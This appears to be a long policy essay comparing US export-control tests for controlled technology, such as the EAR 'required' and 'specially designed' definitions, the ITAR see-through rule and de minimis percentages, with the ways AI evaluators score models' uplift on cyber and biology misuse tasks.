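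Zero Energy also shows a weakness of counting only complete successes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and its successors never failed, so the completion rate went from zero to 100% without warning, even though OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 Sol as highly capable in cybersecurity. A graded test gives more information. The security firm Irregular sets models objectives on real software and hardware, with no planted weakness. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra on 63%.

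### When equal averages conceal different abilities

Two models can complete the same average number of steps and still make very different things possible. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts on The Last Ones, or about 220 in total. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, only a little less than Mythos Preview's failed attempts, so most of the difference between the two models' averages comes from the three attempts that succeeded.

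A model that reached step 22 on every attempt and always stopped there would have the same average as Mythos Preview but would never take over the network. Mythos Preview would be far more dangerous in the hands of an unskilled user. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Repeated attempts would be riskier for the attacker on a real network, where a failure might alert the defenders. AISI's early ranges had no penalty for triggering alerts.

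A more skilled user who could do the last ten steps, but not the first 22, might prefer the steady model because they could rely on it every time. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the average which model is more dangerous without also knowing what the user lacks.

The reason a model stops also matters. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that such results do not show whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. A user with modest knowledge might be able to keep a model to its plan, but only an expert could supply a missing skill.

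Tests can also underestimate cheap models, because their users can afford more attempts than an evaluator makes. AISI put the cost of one full-length attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones, but about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to rule out a low success rate. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 70 attempts.

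### Which stages AI makes cheaper

A step count gives every step equal weight, although some take an attacker far longer than others. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, focuses instead on which costly phases of an attack AI could make cheaper. It begins with a "basket" of representative attack chains, which are sequences of phases such as reconnaissance. To find the bottlenecks, the phases that do most to limit an attack, the researchers used detailed records of real attacks from the security company Mandiant and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in historical cases. Evaluators can then use a model's test results to judge which bottlenecks it could automate or simplify.

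Suppose the three phases of an attack take 5, 20 and 75 hours. A model that does all of the first phase saves 5 hours, while a model that does a third of the last saves 25. Counting completed phases would rank the first model higher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises companies to identify the stages where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage.

The approach depends on whose effort the experts estimate. A phase that takes an expert an hour may be impossible for a novice, so a model that helps with it could matter a great deal even though it saves the expert very little time. Some work also has to be done only by the first attacker. Li and colleagues note that finding a weakness in a valuable target and writing code to exploit it can take years, but once someone has packaged the code, people with much less skill can use it. Historical estimates of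 effort will also become outdated as AI makes some phases easier and others become the bottleneck.

### Combining estimates for separate steps

Some researchers turn judgements about separate steps into an estimate of total harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with a set of attack scenarios and estimates the risk of each without AI. It divides the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The researchers then use performance on two automated tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to help determine how much AI changes each estimate. They combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, which specifies which variables affect which others, and sample from it repeatedly to get a range for the total. They report separately how much AI adds to the efficacy, volume and targets of attacks, so a reader can distinguish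 a rise in the success of attacks from a rise in their number.

If an attack has three necessary steps, its chance of success is

P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2).

The simplest models treat the steps as independent and multiply P(1), P(2) and P(3). The designers of a Bayesian network can instead draw an arrow from one step to another to show that the second depends on the first. If they leave an arrow out, they assume that the two steps affect each other only through other connected variables in the diagram.

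Critics of the independence assumption usually argue that the same skill, money and patience help with every step, so an attacker who succeeds at one is more likely to succeed at the next. The assumption can greatly change the estimated uplift. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack rises from 3.1% to 7.8%, a factor of about 2.5. If anyone who succeeds at one step succeeds at all of them, it rises from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2. In this example, assuming independence gives a much lower chance of completing the attack but a larger relative uplift from the model.

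The results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues show the same kind of error. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks predicts that 1.2% of the internet group and 2.0% of the group with models would complete all three, but 6.6% and 5.2% did. Only nine people completed all three, so the size of the error is uncertain, but people who succeeded at one task were evidently more likely to succeed at the others.

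A network that linked the steps correctly would still need accurate estimates for each one. If one benchmark score informs the estimates for several steps, misreading that score will bias them all in the same direction, and the errors will not cancel out. Someone must also judge what a benchmark score implies about a real attack, even when the rest of the calculation is automatic.

Evaluators face a related problem with ordinary conversations. According to published work, judging each answer alone can miss how much help the answers give together, in the same way that an export official who looks at one shipment at a time can miss an order split across several.

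## Deciding which piece of knowledge is the controlled one

The drawings and manuals for a controlled product usually contain a lot of ordinary engineering. To separate out the sensitive knowledge, BIS applies a rule called the General Technology Note across the whole Commerce Control List. Under the rule's main sentence, reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, BIS controls the export of technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of listed items, according to the provisions in each category. A separate test for "use" depends on how many activities the information covers.

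"Required" has a narrower meaning in the EAR than in everyday English. The EAR define technology as information necessary to make, run or maintain something. When BIS proposed a revised definition in 2015, four commenters wanted it to replace "necessary" with "required", to match the wording proposed for the ITAR. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that BIS refused because "required" describes only certain technology on the control list, and the EAR also cover technology that is on no list. A company's standard method for drilling metal may be necessary for building a controlled machine without being "required" for it.

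### The 400 MHz example

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* limits "required" to the portion of technology or software that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". BIS explains this with an imaginary product, X, which it controls only if X operates at or above 400 megahertz (MHz). A manufacturer using production technologies A, B and C can reach no more than 399 MHz, but adding D and E lets it reach 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are therefore "required" technology, even though the manufacturer uses all five to make the controlled version.

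The answer is this clear only because BIS's example has a sharp threshold at 400 MHz. A product that runs at 399 MHz might be almost as useful to a foreign military as one that runs at 400 MHz, yet the technology for making it would fall outside the control. Any threshold would have this problem, but exporters can at least tell which side of this one they are on.

The contributions in BIS's example are also easy to separate, which is often untrue of real techniques. Suppose that A, B and C together reach 399 MHz, that A, B and D do too, and that all four reach 400. An official who treats A, B and C as the ordinary set will conclude that D makes the difference, while one who starts with A, B and D will conclude that C does. BIS's example avoids this problem because A, B and C come first.

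The example also assumes that the recipient has technologies A, B and C or can develop them, because D and E alone don't complete the set. The table shows the outcome for other recipients, if all five technologies are needed to reach 400 MHz.

| What the recipient already has | What the recipient still needs | Which of those pieces are "required" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | D and E | D and E |
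| A, B, D and E | C | None |
| None of the five | All five | D and E |

The manufacturer in the middle row lacks only C, which the General Technology Note does not control. A catch-all control might still apply if the sender knew that C was for a weapons programme. Someone who has none of the five pieces could receive D and E, the only controlled ones, and be no closer to making anything.

D and E may also have other uses. Under the definition, different products may share "required" technology, so D does not stop being controlled just because a company also uses it in an ordinary product.

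In 2015 BIS proposed a separate definition of "peculiarly responsible". It would have covered any information used to develop, produce or maintain an item, unless the information met one of several exceptions, such as being identical to information used in an uncontrolled product already in production. Twelve commenters objected that the proposal was confusing and would dramatically expand the controls. BIS agreed and dropped it, but reworded the 400 MHz example to describe D and E as "peculiarly responsible" for making the controlled product. The disagreement was largely over whether exporters should start by treating all such information as controlled and then look for exceptions, or start by looking for the few pieces that make the difference between a controlled and an uncontrolled product, as they do under the surviving definition.

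### When there is no number to cross

Many list entries set no numerical threshold like 400 MHz. In Note 2 to the definition of "required", BIS explains that "characteristics" and "functions" have their ordinary dictionary meanings unless a regulation defines them. Its example is an entry for military aircraft that sets no performance level and covers aircraft specially designed "for military use". Any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use is therefore "required", and this applies "regardless of significance".

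This weakens the idea of a threshold. In the 400 MHz example, D and E have to improve the product enough to cross one. Under Note 2, technology can be controlled even if it doesn't improve the aircraft and isn't difficult to develop. A procedure for fitting a bracket that exists only on military aircraft could be controlled, while the much harder work of designing an efficient wing might not be if civil manufacturers use the same methods.

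In another BIS example, a company modifies a civil aircraft switch to work in a military aircraft. The technology common to both versions keeps its civil classification, and only the additional or different technology for the military version goes under the military entry. As in the 400 MHz example, BIS controls the difference between two products, but here the difference could be trivial.

A practical argument for ignoring significance is that officials would otherwise have to judge how much each detail adds to an aircraft's military value, and exporters would have to guess their decisions. A company can more easily check whether it uses the same technique on its civil products. The disadvantage is that technology may count as "required" even if it doesn't matter very much.

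BIS also classifies the technology for a part separately from the technology for the whole. Information "required" to make an aircraft component that falls under the EAR also falls under the EAR, even if the component will go into an aircraft that falls under the ITAR. An exporter therefore has to decide which item a drawing is about before asking whether the drawing is "required" for that item.

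### "Directly related" information and the Edler case

The ITAR definition of technical data, reproduced in Stanford University's *Export Controls Decision Tree*, uses "required" for information and "directly related" for software. An archived version of the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls' *The United States Munitions List* also uses "directly related" for information about manufacturing.

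BIS wrote in 2016 that, apart from technical data named specifically on the Munitions List, the ITAR cover technical data only if it is directly related to a defense article. Information does not qualify merely because someone could use it with the article or because it relates generally to how the article works. DDTC planned to propose a definition of "directly related". Until then, exporters were to use the dictionary or industry meaning and ask DDTC if still in doubt.

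A federal appeals court had already narrowed the ITAR in *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978). The Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) recounts the facts. Edler Industries, an American aerospace company, agreed to give a French company technical assistance and data about a tape-wrapping programme. The Office of Munitions Control, the State Department office that then ran the ITAR, refused to license the exports because they would violate US policy. Edler carried out the contract anyway, sending information while its applications were pending and after the refusal.

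A trial court convicted the company and Vernon Edler of exporting technical data without a licence. According to Judge Ely's opinion, the company received a $25,000 fine. Edler received a two-year suspended sentence, with conditions that included ten weekends in custody. The defendants argued in part that the information was speech under the First Amendment, and that the government could not require a licence for speech in advance.

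The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit accepted part of this defence. It kept the regulations but read them as covering only technical data "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List". If information could have both peaceful and military uses, the exporter also had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The court thought a broader reading would seriously interfere with the exchange of scientific and technological information. Under the narrower reading, the regulations controlled the conduct of helping foreign companies obtain military equipment and expertise, so the licence requirement did not unconstitutionally restrain speech. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial court had read the regulations too broadly.

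The State Department later adopted the court's reading. In *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, a defense of the government's export controls on encryption software in another case, Hunger, Yamaguchi and colleagues (1996) noted that the department had said so more than eleven years earlier.

"Significantly" in Edler and "regardless of significance" in Note 2 belong to different regulations and concern different things, despite their apparent conflict. The court was describing how closely information must relate to a listed article, while Note 2 concerns how important the information is once it is peculiar to the controlled characteristic. A minor detail found only in military aircraft would satisfy Note 2. It is less clear that it would be "significantly" related to the aircraft under Edler, so an exporter could reasonably expect the two tests to give different answers.

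The Department of Justice had doubts about relying on the recipient's intentions. In a footnote to its 1981 opinion, it argued that the danger comes from the technical capacity created abroad. A foreign company may have no present plan to make arms, but the help will make it able to do so. The department therefore thought there was a "respectable argument" that the government could require a licence for direct help with sensitive technology even without such a plan. This brings the legal question close to uplift, because the capacity created depends on what the company could do before, but the department did not propose measuring uplift. It also warned that Edler, which concerned a company that had agreed to help a particular foreign firm, did not justify requiring a licence whenever a speaker had reason to think that someone abroad might misuse the information.

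### Parts and the "specially designed" test

Parts raise the same problem as drawings, since most parts in a controlled machine would be harmless elsewhere. Some entries name the parts they cover. For example, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* lists barrels, triggers and hammers if they are "specially designed" for certain firearms. Other entries cover any part specially designed for a listed item.

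An item can meet the definition of "specially designed" in two ways. Its development may have given it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance, characteristics or functions in the relevant entry. It can also qualify by being a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with an item on the Commerce Control List or the Munitions List. By itself, this second rule would cover a cup holder made for a military truck.

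BIS then releases a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software if any one of six conditions applies:

1. The government has formally classified it as EAR99, or under a list paragraph that does not use "specially designed" as a criterion.
2. It is a fastener, such as a screw, bolt or rivet, or another basic item such as a washer, spring or length of wire.
3. It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as something used in an uncontrolled item that is or was in production.
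4. Its developers knew that it would go into both listed and uncontrolled items.
5. Its developers intended it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
6. Its developers knew that it would go only into uncontrolled items.

This list simplifies how BIS treats items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. For these purposes, BIS treats them much like uncontrolled items, although the details differ between the conditions.

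BIS does not treat a screw as "specially designed", whatever its "form" or "fit", even if its unusual shape suits only one fighter aircraft and the aircraft cannot fly without it. The likely reason is that almost every machine contains fasteners, so controlling them would create an enormous number of licence applications and keep very little from anyone. A part is therefore not controlled just because it is indispensable. Under Note 2, by contrast, an unimportant piece of information can be "required" if it is peculiar to a military use.

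The production condition lets a part's status change over time. Once an uncontrolled product in production uses an equivalent part, BIS no longer treats the part as specially designed. In BIS's example, a gasket made for tractors in one lightly controlled entry is released because ordinary pick-up trucks also use it. Evaluators make a similar adjustment when they add newly available tools to the baseline. But BIS asks only whether the equivalent part is or was in production, not whether the foreign buyer can get one. "General technology" has no such release, since technology can be "required" even when different products share it.

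The conditions that depend on developers' intentions need evidence from the time of development, such as design documents, marketing plans or contracts. Without such records, BIS does not grant the release. If two companies each develop the same new part for general use but only one keeps records, the part could receive two classifications. Relying on intent makes some sense for hardware, because a part's original purpose often limits what it can do. Intent would be a poor guide to an AI model, because developers design general models for many uses, and a harmful ability can appear without anyone planning it.

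BIS uses a garage door opener to explain what "peculiarly responsible" means for hardware. One control list entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener also sends a signal that makes another device act, and someone might misuse it with explosives, but it is not specially designed for that purpose because it lacks the properties that distinguish the listed equipment. To be peculiarly responsible, equipment must have "a direct and proximate causal relationship that is central or special" to the listed function, so the possibility of misuse is not enough.

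Some missile controls use a much broader test. In these controls, BIS defines "usable in" and "capable of" as suitable for a particular purpose, even if nobody configured or modified the item for it. For example, any memory circuit built to a military specification would be "capable of" operating in a guidance system, but the same circuit might be released from a "specially designed" entry as a general-purpose part. The choice of phrase can therefore determine whether a part is controlled before anyone examines how much it would help.

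The nuclear phrase "especially designed or prepared" is closer to "specially designed". It comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets countries supply equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material only if the nuclear material is under international safeguards. The treaty does not define the phrase, but supplier countries have published lists of what they think it covers. "Prepared" suggests that adapting something for nuclear use can be enough. The EAR instead treat a modified design as a new item. Both approaches depend on what the equipment was made or adapted to do, and neither requires a finding that the buyer could not manage without it.

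Some genetic elements are controlled because of what they do. The Australia Group's controls cover those that pose a significant hazard to human, animal or plant health, directly or through what they produce, or that could create or increase an organism's ability to cause disease. An element can therefore be controlled even if nobody designed it to cause harm. This criterion is closer to how evaluators think because it starts from a harmful effect, but it still describes the material rather than the recipient's skill.

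### The distinctive piece and the hardest step

Like BIS in the 400 MHz example, an evaluator who looks for the hardest step in a dangerous task sets aside the routine work and focuses on what makes the difference to the result. Google DeepMind's researchers proposed finding the stages of a cyberattack that take attackers the most resources. This approach likewise gives little weight to help with stages that already take few resources.

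The distinctive piece of a project may not be the hardest. BIS looks for technology peculiar to the controlled item, which an expert may find easy, while the hardest part of the work may use techniques common to many industries. Difficulty also depends on who is doing the work. An experienced engineer who has A, B and C may get stuck on D, while a beginner may never get past A.

BIS chose not to make the definition of technology depend on the recipient's ability. The proposed version included information "gleaned" by looking at equipment. A commenter objected that this word made the information's value depend on the viewer's capability, "which is unknowable and unquantifiable". BIS agreed and changed the word to "revealed". This is sensible for a licensing rule, since an exporter needs to know before a factory visit whether it will need permission, and cannot test every visitor's engineering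 ability. Evaluators do try to measure capability, at least for groups of people, because they need to know it to estimate uplift.

Where the EAR do mention a recipient's ability, they assume the recipient has it. BIS defines "build-to-print technology" as production information sufficient for "an inherently capable end user" to make or repair something from engineering drawings, without learning the design methods or needing the provider's help. The definition works because it specifies a capable recipient, since the same drawings could be useless to a novice. An evaluator who found that a model could produce accurate drawings would still have to test whether the people of concern could build anything from them.

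The rule in Edler also depends on the recipient's intended use of the information, but not on what the recipient can already do. A skilled company and an inexperienced one could intend the same use and gain very different amounts from the same information.

An evaluator who borrowed the export approach would give most weight to knowledge specific to weapons. Li and colleagues did something like this when they chose components for the WMDP benchmark that were useful mainly for attacks. This is a reasonable way to choose test questions because it avoids treating everyone who knows biology as dangerous, but it could miss much of the help that novices need. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the best evidence that models helped was in cell culture, an ordinary laboratory skill with many harmless uses. A control on weapons-specific knowledge would probably not cover most advice about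 cell culture, even though that may be the step that stops some novices.

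## Deciding how complete a set of pieces must be

An exporter who has identified the controlled knowledge still needs to know how much of it a recipient can have before the transfer needs a licence. Under some US rules the recipient has to receive every listed kind of information, while under others one part is enough. For many foreign-made goods, BIS uses a percentage. Evaluators face a similar choice between scoring a model's help step by step and counting only completed tasks.

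### The dispute over "use" technology

Some entries on the Commerce Control List control technology for the "use" of an item. BIS's *Part 772* defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS takes the word "and" literally, so information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six activities. Information that covers the other five but omits refurbishing does not count.

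In March 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended changing "and" to "or" in the definition of "use". The inspector general had concluded that BIS's policies could let foreign nationals from countries of concern get access to controlled technology, and had found that companies, universities and BIS's own staff interpreted "use" inconsistently. BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006) recounts the dispute that followed.

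Changing "and" to "or" would have greatly widened the control. It now covers only the combination of all six activities, but it would have covered any of the 63 possible combinations of one or more.

In March 2005 BIS published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which asks for views before an agency drafts a rule. BIS received 311 comments, including submissions from 88 academic institutions, 22 companies and 25 trade associations. Most commenters who discussed "use" opposed the change. Many warned that a foreign student who merely operated a controlled instrument could need a licence, and that the applications would burden their organisations and BIS. Academic commenters also defended the existing definition on principle, arguing that only the six activities together justified a licence requirement.

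Some companies expected the change to make little difference because many of them already treated any one of the six activities as enough to count as use. They thought exporters could reasonably read the six as examples.

Neither side had much evidence. Commenters pointed out that the inspector general had found no illegal transfers of controlled "use" technology in federal laboratories, universities or companies. But the commenters had not measured the burden either. Many gave the number of foreign nationals in their organisations, but BIS noted that they generally did not say how many of their items had controlled "use" technology, which would have been more useful.

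BIS withdrew the proposal in May 2006 and kept "and" in the definition. It expected "or" to bring in many more licence applications "without a corresponding benefit to national security". BIS also said it required all six activities because together they would teach a foreign national enough to replicate the controlled item or improve its performance. The definition dates from the Cold War, when the United States and its allies worried that the Eastern Bloc would copy Western equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement later adopted it unchanged.

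This is a good reason not to require a licence whenever a student switches on an instrument, but a weaker reason to ignore someone who has learned five of the six activities. Overhauling a machine may involve taking most of it apart, so overhaul instructions could reveal more about its design than instructions for the other five activities combined. Conversely, a technician could learn all six and still not know how to manufacture the machine.

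BIS partly dealt with the second problem in questions and answers published after the withdrawal. Even complete "use" technology does not meet the "required" test if it would not enable an operator to replicate or improve the design, unless operating the item directly relates to making or using weapons of mass destruction or missiles. Technology that fails the test is probably EAR99. BIS therefore has a test of completeness and a separate test of what the information makes possible. The second test is much closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but it is harder to apply because the exporter has to predict what someone could do with the information.

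An exporter also has to decide whether to add up what it has shared at different times. A company might teach a new employee to operate equipment in January and to repair it in June. In its answers, BIS refers to the technology "available to the foreign national", which suggests that an exporter should consider all the technology the person can access rather than judge each conversation separately.

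In its *Deemed Exports Webinar* (2007), BIS told exporters that using controlled equipment is not in itself a deemed export, and that operating a controlled item rarely involves transferring "required" use technology. However, information that covers only some of the six activities is still "technology" under the EAR, so a catch-all control may apply to it.

### When one activity is enough

BIS can avoid the all-six test by leaving the word "use" out of a list entry and naming the activities instead. Under a note in BIS's definitions, an entry that names one or more of the six activities covers only those.

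BIS took this approach in the "600 series", the entries it began adding in 2013 for military items, many of which used to be on the US Munitions List. The technology entry for military ground vehicles, for example, lists operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "or" refurbishing, so information about repair alone can need a licence if it meets the separate "required" test.

So BIS adopted for military items the word it had rejected for "use" technology in general. It probably did so because the ITAR already controlled information about operating or repairing these items separately, and BIS did not want the controls to lapse when the items moved to its own list. The type of harm also supports the choice. BIS based the all-six test on the danger that someone would copy a machine. Repair instructions may be only a small part of what a manufacturer needs to do that, but they may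 be all an army needs to get a broken vehicle back into service.

### The minimum needed to run a machine

A licence to export a machine would be of little value if the seller could not explain how to run it. Part of the EAR's License Exception TSU therefore allows sellers to export, without an individual licence, the minimum technology necessary to install, operate, check and repair a lawfully exported item. This permission does not cover technology for developing or producing the item.

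Here BIS sets an upper limit on completeness. The buyer can have the minimum information needed to keep the machine working, but the seller needs some other authorisation for controlled information beyond that. The permitted activities do not include overhaul or refurbishing, which fits BIS's concern about copying. "Minimum" is difficult to apply because a repair manual could easily explain why the designers chose a particular material, which might help a rival manufacturer much more than it helps a mechanic.

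BIS's *Part 740* excludes some technology for military aircraft and their engines from this exception. That technology qualifies only for an exception that covers government users.

### Kits and unfinished parts

BIS may classify a package of parts by its most sensitive part. BIS's *Category 0*, the part of the Commerce Control List that includes firearms, applies this rule to kits of firearm parts that companies customarily sell and export together. If nine parts in a kit are lightly controlled and the tenth is more restricted, the whole kit gets the tenth part's classification. A complete firearm taken apart and packed as a kit is still classified as a firearm. This prevents exporters from getting easier treatment by packing a restricted part with ordinary ones or by dismantling a whole firearm.

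BIS also controls some unfinished parts. It treats a casting or forging for a military ground vehicle as the finished part once its material, mechanical properties, shape or function clearly identifies it as that part. The casting may still be useless to anyone without the right machine tools. BIS can apply this test by examining the object, whereas a test of usefulness would also require knowing what equipment the recipient has.

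The same group of entries includes an all-or-nothing test for hardware. One paragraph covers unarmed vehicles derived from civilian ones only if they have all four of these features: a specified level of ballistic protection, drive to both the front and rear wheels, a weight rating above 4,500 kilograms, and a design suited to off-road use. Each feature has ordinary uses, so the combination is a better sign of a military purpose than any one of them. An all-or-nothing rule is sensible here because BIS is trying to recognise a type of vehicle and does not have to estimate how much each feature would help.

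### The percentage rule for foreign-made goods

BIS also has to decide how much American content brings a foreign product under US rules. Before March 1987, any amount was enough. BIS's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008) explains that allies strongly objected to US claims of authority over products with only trivial American content. BIS introduced thresholds to ease what had become a major trade dispute. It simplified the rules in 2008, partly to reduce the pressure on foreign manufacturers to "design out" American parts.

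The thresholds are known as de minimis levels, meaning amounts too small to matter. BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734* gives the calculation:

US content (%) = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of foreign-made product) × 100

BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* usually sets the limit at 25%, but lowers it to 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran. A product at or below the limit is outside the EAR.

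BIS's *Reexport Controls*, a set of training slides, has an example in which a French company buys an American chip for $20, builds it into a circuit board and sells the board to a British customer for $100. The chip would need a licence to go to Britain, so its full value counts. The American content is therefore 20%, and the board is outside the EAR unless a special rule applies. If the customer were in Iran, the limit would be 10% and the board would fall under the EAR. If the company cut the price of the board to $75, the American content would rise to 26.7% and the British sale would also fall under the EAR, although the board and the chip would be the same.

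Only American content that would need a licence for the product's destination counts, so the same board can have different percentages for different countries. A part counts as incorporated if it is essential to the product's functioning, customarily included in the sale and exported with the product. BIS does not count American technology that a foreign company used to design or make the product, so a product could depend heavily on that technology and still have a percentage of zero. A separate "direct product" rule covers some goods made with American technology.

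The percentage also depends on what counts as a separate product. Suppose a foreign company builds a flight data recorder with American parts, and another company installs it in an aircraft. According to Pillsbury's *Commerce Department Clarifies Second Incorporation Rule*, BIS used such a recorder as an example of a "discrete product", one that companies regularly sell on its own. Once a discrete product goes into a larger one, the calculation for the larger product can exclude the discrete product's American parts.

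BIS uses similar percentages for foreign technology that includes US technology, but a company must send BIS a report on its calculation before relying on them for the first time. In 2008 BIS ended this requirement for software but kept it for technology, partly because the scope and value of technology are harder to calculate. Evaluators would have at least as much trouble valuing one paragraph of advice.

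The percentage rule mainly limits US jurisdiction over other countries' products, and BIS drops it when the content is sensitive enough. There is no minimum for most "600 series" content when the foreign product is going to a country under a US arms embargo, or for certain gas turbine engine technology, even if someone abroad has only "consulted" it.

### The ITAR see-through rule

The ITAR have no general de minimis level. Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?* explains that if a company builds an article from the Munitions List into a larger article, the larger one comes under the ITAR. Exporters call this the see-through rule, because officials look through the product to the part inside. A $50 munitions part can bring a whole $50 million aircraft under the ITAR, even though it accounts for only 0.0001% of the aircraft's value.

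According to Learn Export Compliance's *Navigating the ITAR See-Through Rule*, the rule is meant to protect technology that someone could get at by taking a finished product apart. The EAR, by contrast, generally classify the product as a whole, so how a company ships a part can affect its classification. Under BIS's *Part 770*, for example, bearings shipped as spares or replacements fall under their own entry.

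The argument about dismantling is persuasive if the part still works after someone removes it, and less so if the part is hard to recover or easy to buy elsewhere. The State Department once proposed an exemption that would have limited the ITAR to cases where diversion of the embedded part was a realistic concern. Visual Compliance's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* describes one condition of the exemption, that removing the part would make the larger product inoperable. This might have protected against some kinds of diversion, since a buyer would have to sacrifice the product to get the part, but it would not have stopped a buyer willing to do that.

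The see-through rule has exceptions. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, certain munitions parts are no longer subject to the ITAR when a company integrates them into particular products subject to the EAR, including some military aircraft. However, BIS always counts these parts as controlled content and applies a 0% de minimis limit if the foreign-made product is going to a country under a US arms embargo.

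### Splitting an order

A limit on the size of a transfer is easy to evade if officials consider each shipment alone. License Exception LVS lets exporters send certain goods to many countries without individual licences if the order is within the dollar limit for that list entry. BIS prohibits exporters from splitting an order to get under the limit, and bars both exporters and buyers from structuring or adjusting orders to meet it.

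BIS also sets an annual cap of 12 times the limit on goods under one list entry going to the same recipient. If the limit is $5,000, the recipient can get no more than $60,000 worth of those goods in a calendar year under this exception. The cap applies even if the goods travel through several intermediaries. BIS lets an exporter send a genuine order in two shipments if the whole order is within the limit.

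Goods under different entries have separate limits. In BIS's example, an $8,000 order qualifies because it consists of $3,500 of goods under one entry and $4,500 under another, each with a limit of $5,000. BIS does not ask whether the two groups of goods will go into the same machine. This keeps the calculation simple, but it makes the rule much better at detecting repeated purchases of one thing than the gradual assembly of a complete set.

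An evaluator who assesses a model's answers together has to choose which ones to group, such as those in one conversation or all those that one account received in a month. The usefulness of answers also can't be added up like the dollar values of shipments, because two answers may repeat each other, or each may be useless without the other.

### Passwords and keys

A password that contains no technical information can still give someone an entire set of controlled drawings. BIS uses the term "access information" for anything that lets a person read encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form, including decryption keys, network access codes and passwords. Under section 734.19 of the EAR, someone who would need authorisation to transfer the technology needs comparable authorisation to transfer the password if they know that doing so would release the technology without the required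 authorisation.

Without this rule, an exporter could send an encrypted file and its password separately and argue that neither revealed anything. The rule also makes the status of a piece depend on what the recipient can already get, so the same password would release nothing to a person with no access to the file. The kit and percentage rules do not depend on what the recipient can already get.

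An answer from an AI model can have a similar effect if it corrects the one mistake that has been stopping a user. But the comparison has limits. A password either opens a file or does not, and an exporter can usually find out what the file contains, while an evaluator may have no way to know what else the user has or whether one correction will be enough.

### How these rules compare with test scores

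Suppose a project needs six pieces that cost $100 in total. Five are ordinary and cost $19 each, and the sixth is rare but costs only $5. The table shows which deliveries would count under three simplified rules.

| Delivery | Counts only if all six are present | Counts if any one is present | Counts if worth more than 25% of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary pieces ($95) | No | Yes | Yes |
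| The rare piece ($5) | No | Yes | No |
| Full set ($100) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the recipient already has the five ordinary pieces, the $5 delivery completes the project. The all-six rule misses this delivery because the supplier sent only one piece, and the percentage rule misses it because the piece is cheap. The any-one rule correctly catches it, but would also catch a supplier who sent a single ordinary piece to someone who had none of the others.

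The all-or-nothing approach can miss dangers, because two suppliers could each send three of six required pieces and neither delivery would count. But it does not restrict ordinary work, which is why so many universities defended BIS's definition of "use".

A rule triggered by any single part is prone to false alarms, because almost any serious project uses some sensitive part or fact. The closest equivalent in AI testing is a test that a model fails if it gives even one dangerous answer. Such a test can help check a safeguard, but it does not measure uplift.

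Partial credit resembles the percentage rule and can fail in the same way, because many easy steps can outweigh the one that matters. BIS can use market prices as weights. Prices measure danger poorly, but exporters can usually find them. Evaluators have to choose their own weights, and another team could reasonably choose different ones and rank the same two models in the opposite order.

Requiring end-to-end success resembles BIS's all-six test, except that it measures what the participant achieves rather than what the recipient receives. If a participant can already do five steps and a model helps with the sixth, an end-to-end trial may record a success even though the model supplied only one piece. The weakness of such a trial is that it records nothing until someone finishes, which few people did in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

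## Deciding what public availability takes out of control

US and European export rules all exclude public information from licensing, and the exclusion can apply even to information that is specific to a weapon and complete enough to use. Agencies would gain little by licensing what anyone can read in a library, and in the United States, requiring a licence to publish would also raise First Amendment problems. But the rules differ on what counts as public, and none clearly settles whether the exclusion still applies when someone gathers public facts into something more useful than any of its sources.

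### Published information, the public domain and research

The EAR exclusion is the broadest for information that is already available. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology is "published", and therefore outside the EAR, once someone makes it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. Releasing it through a public library, an open conference or an ordinary website qualifies. So does sending a manuscript to a journal's editors or reviewers, if the author intends the information to become public on acceptance.

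Some encryption software stays under the EAR even after it is published. So do certain files for making firearms that are posted online in a format ready to feed into a machine tool or 3D printer. The firearms exception is unusual because it depends on how little work remains for the user. A printed book on gunsmithing would be outside the EAR even if it contained much of the same information.

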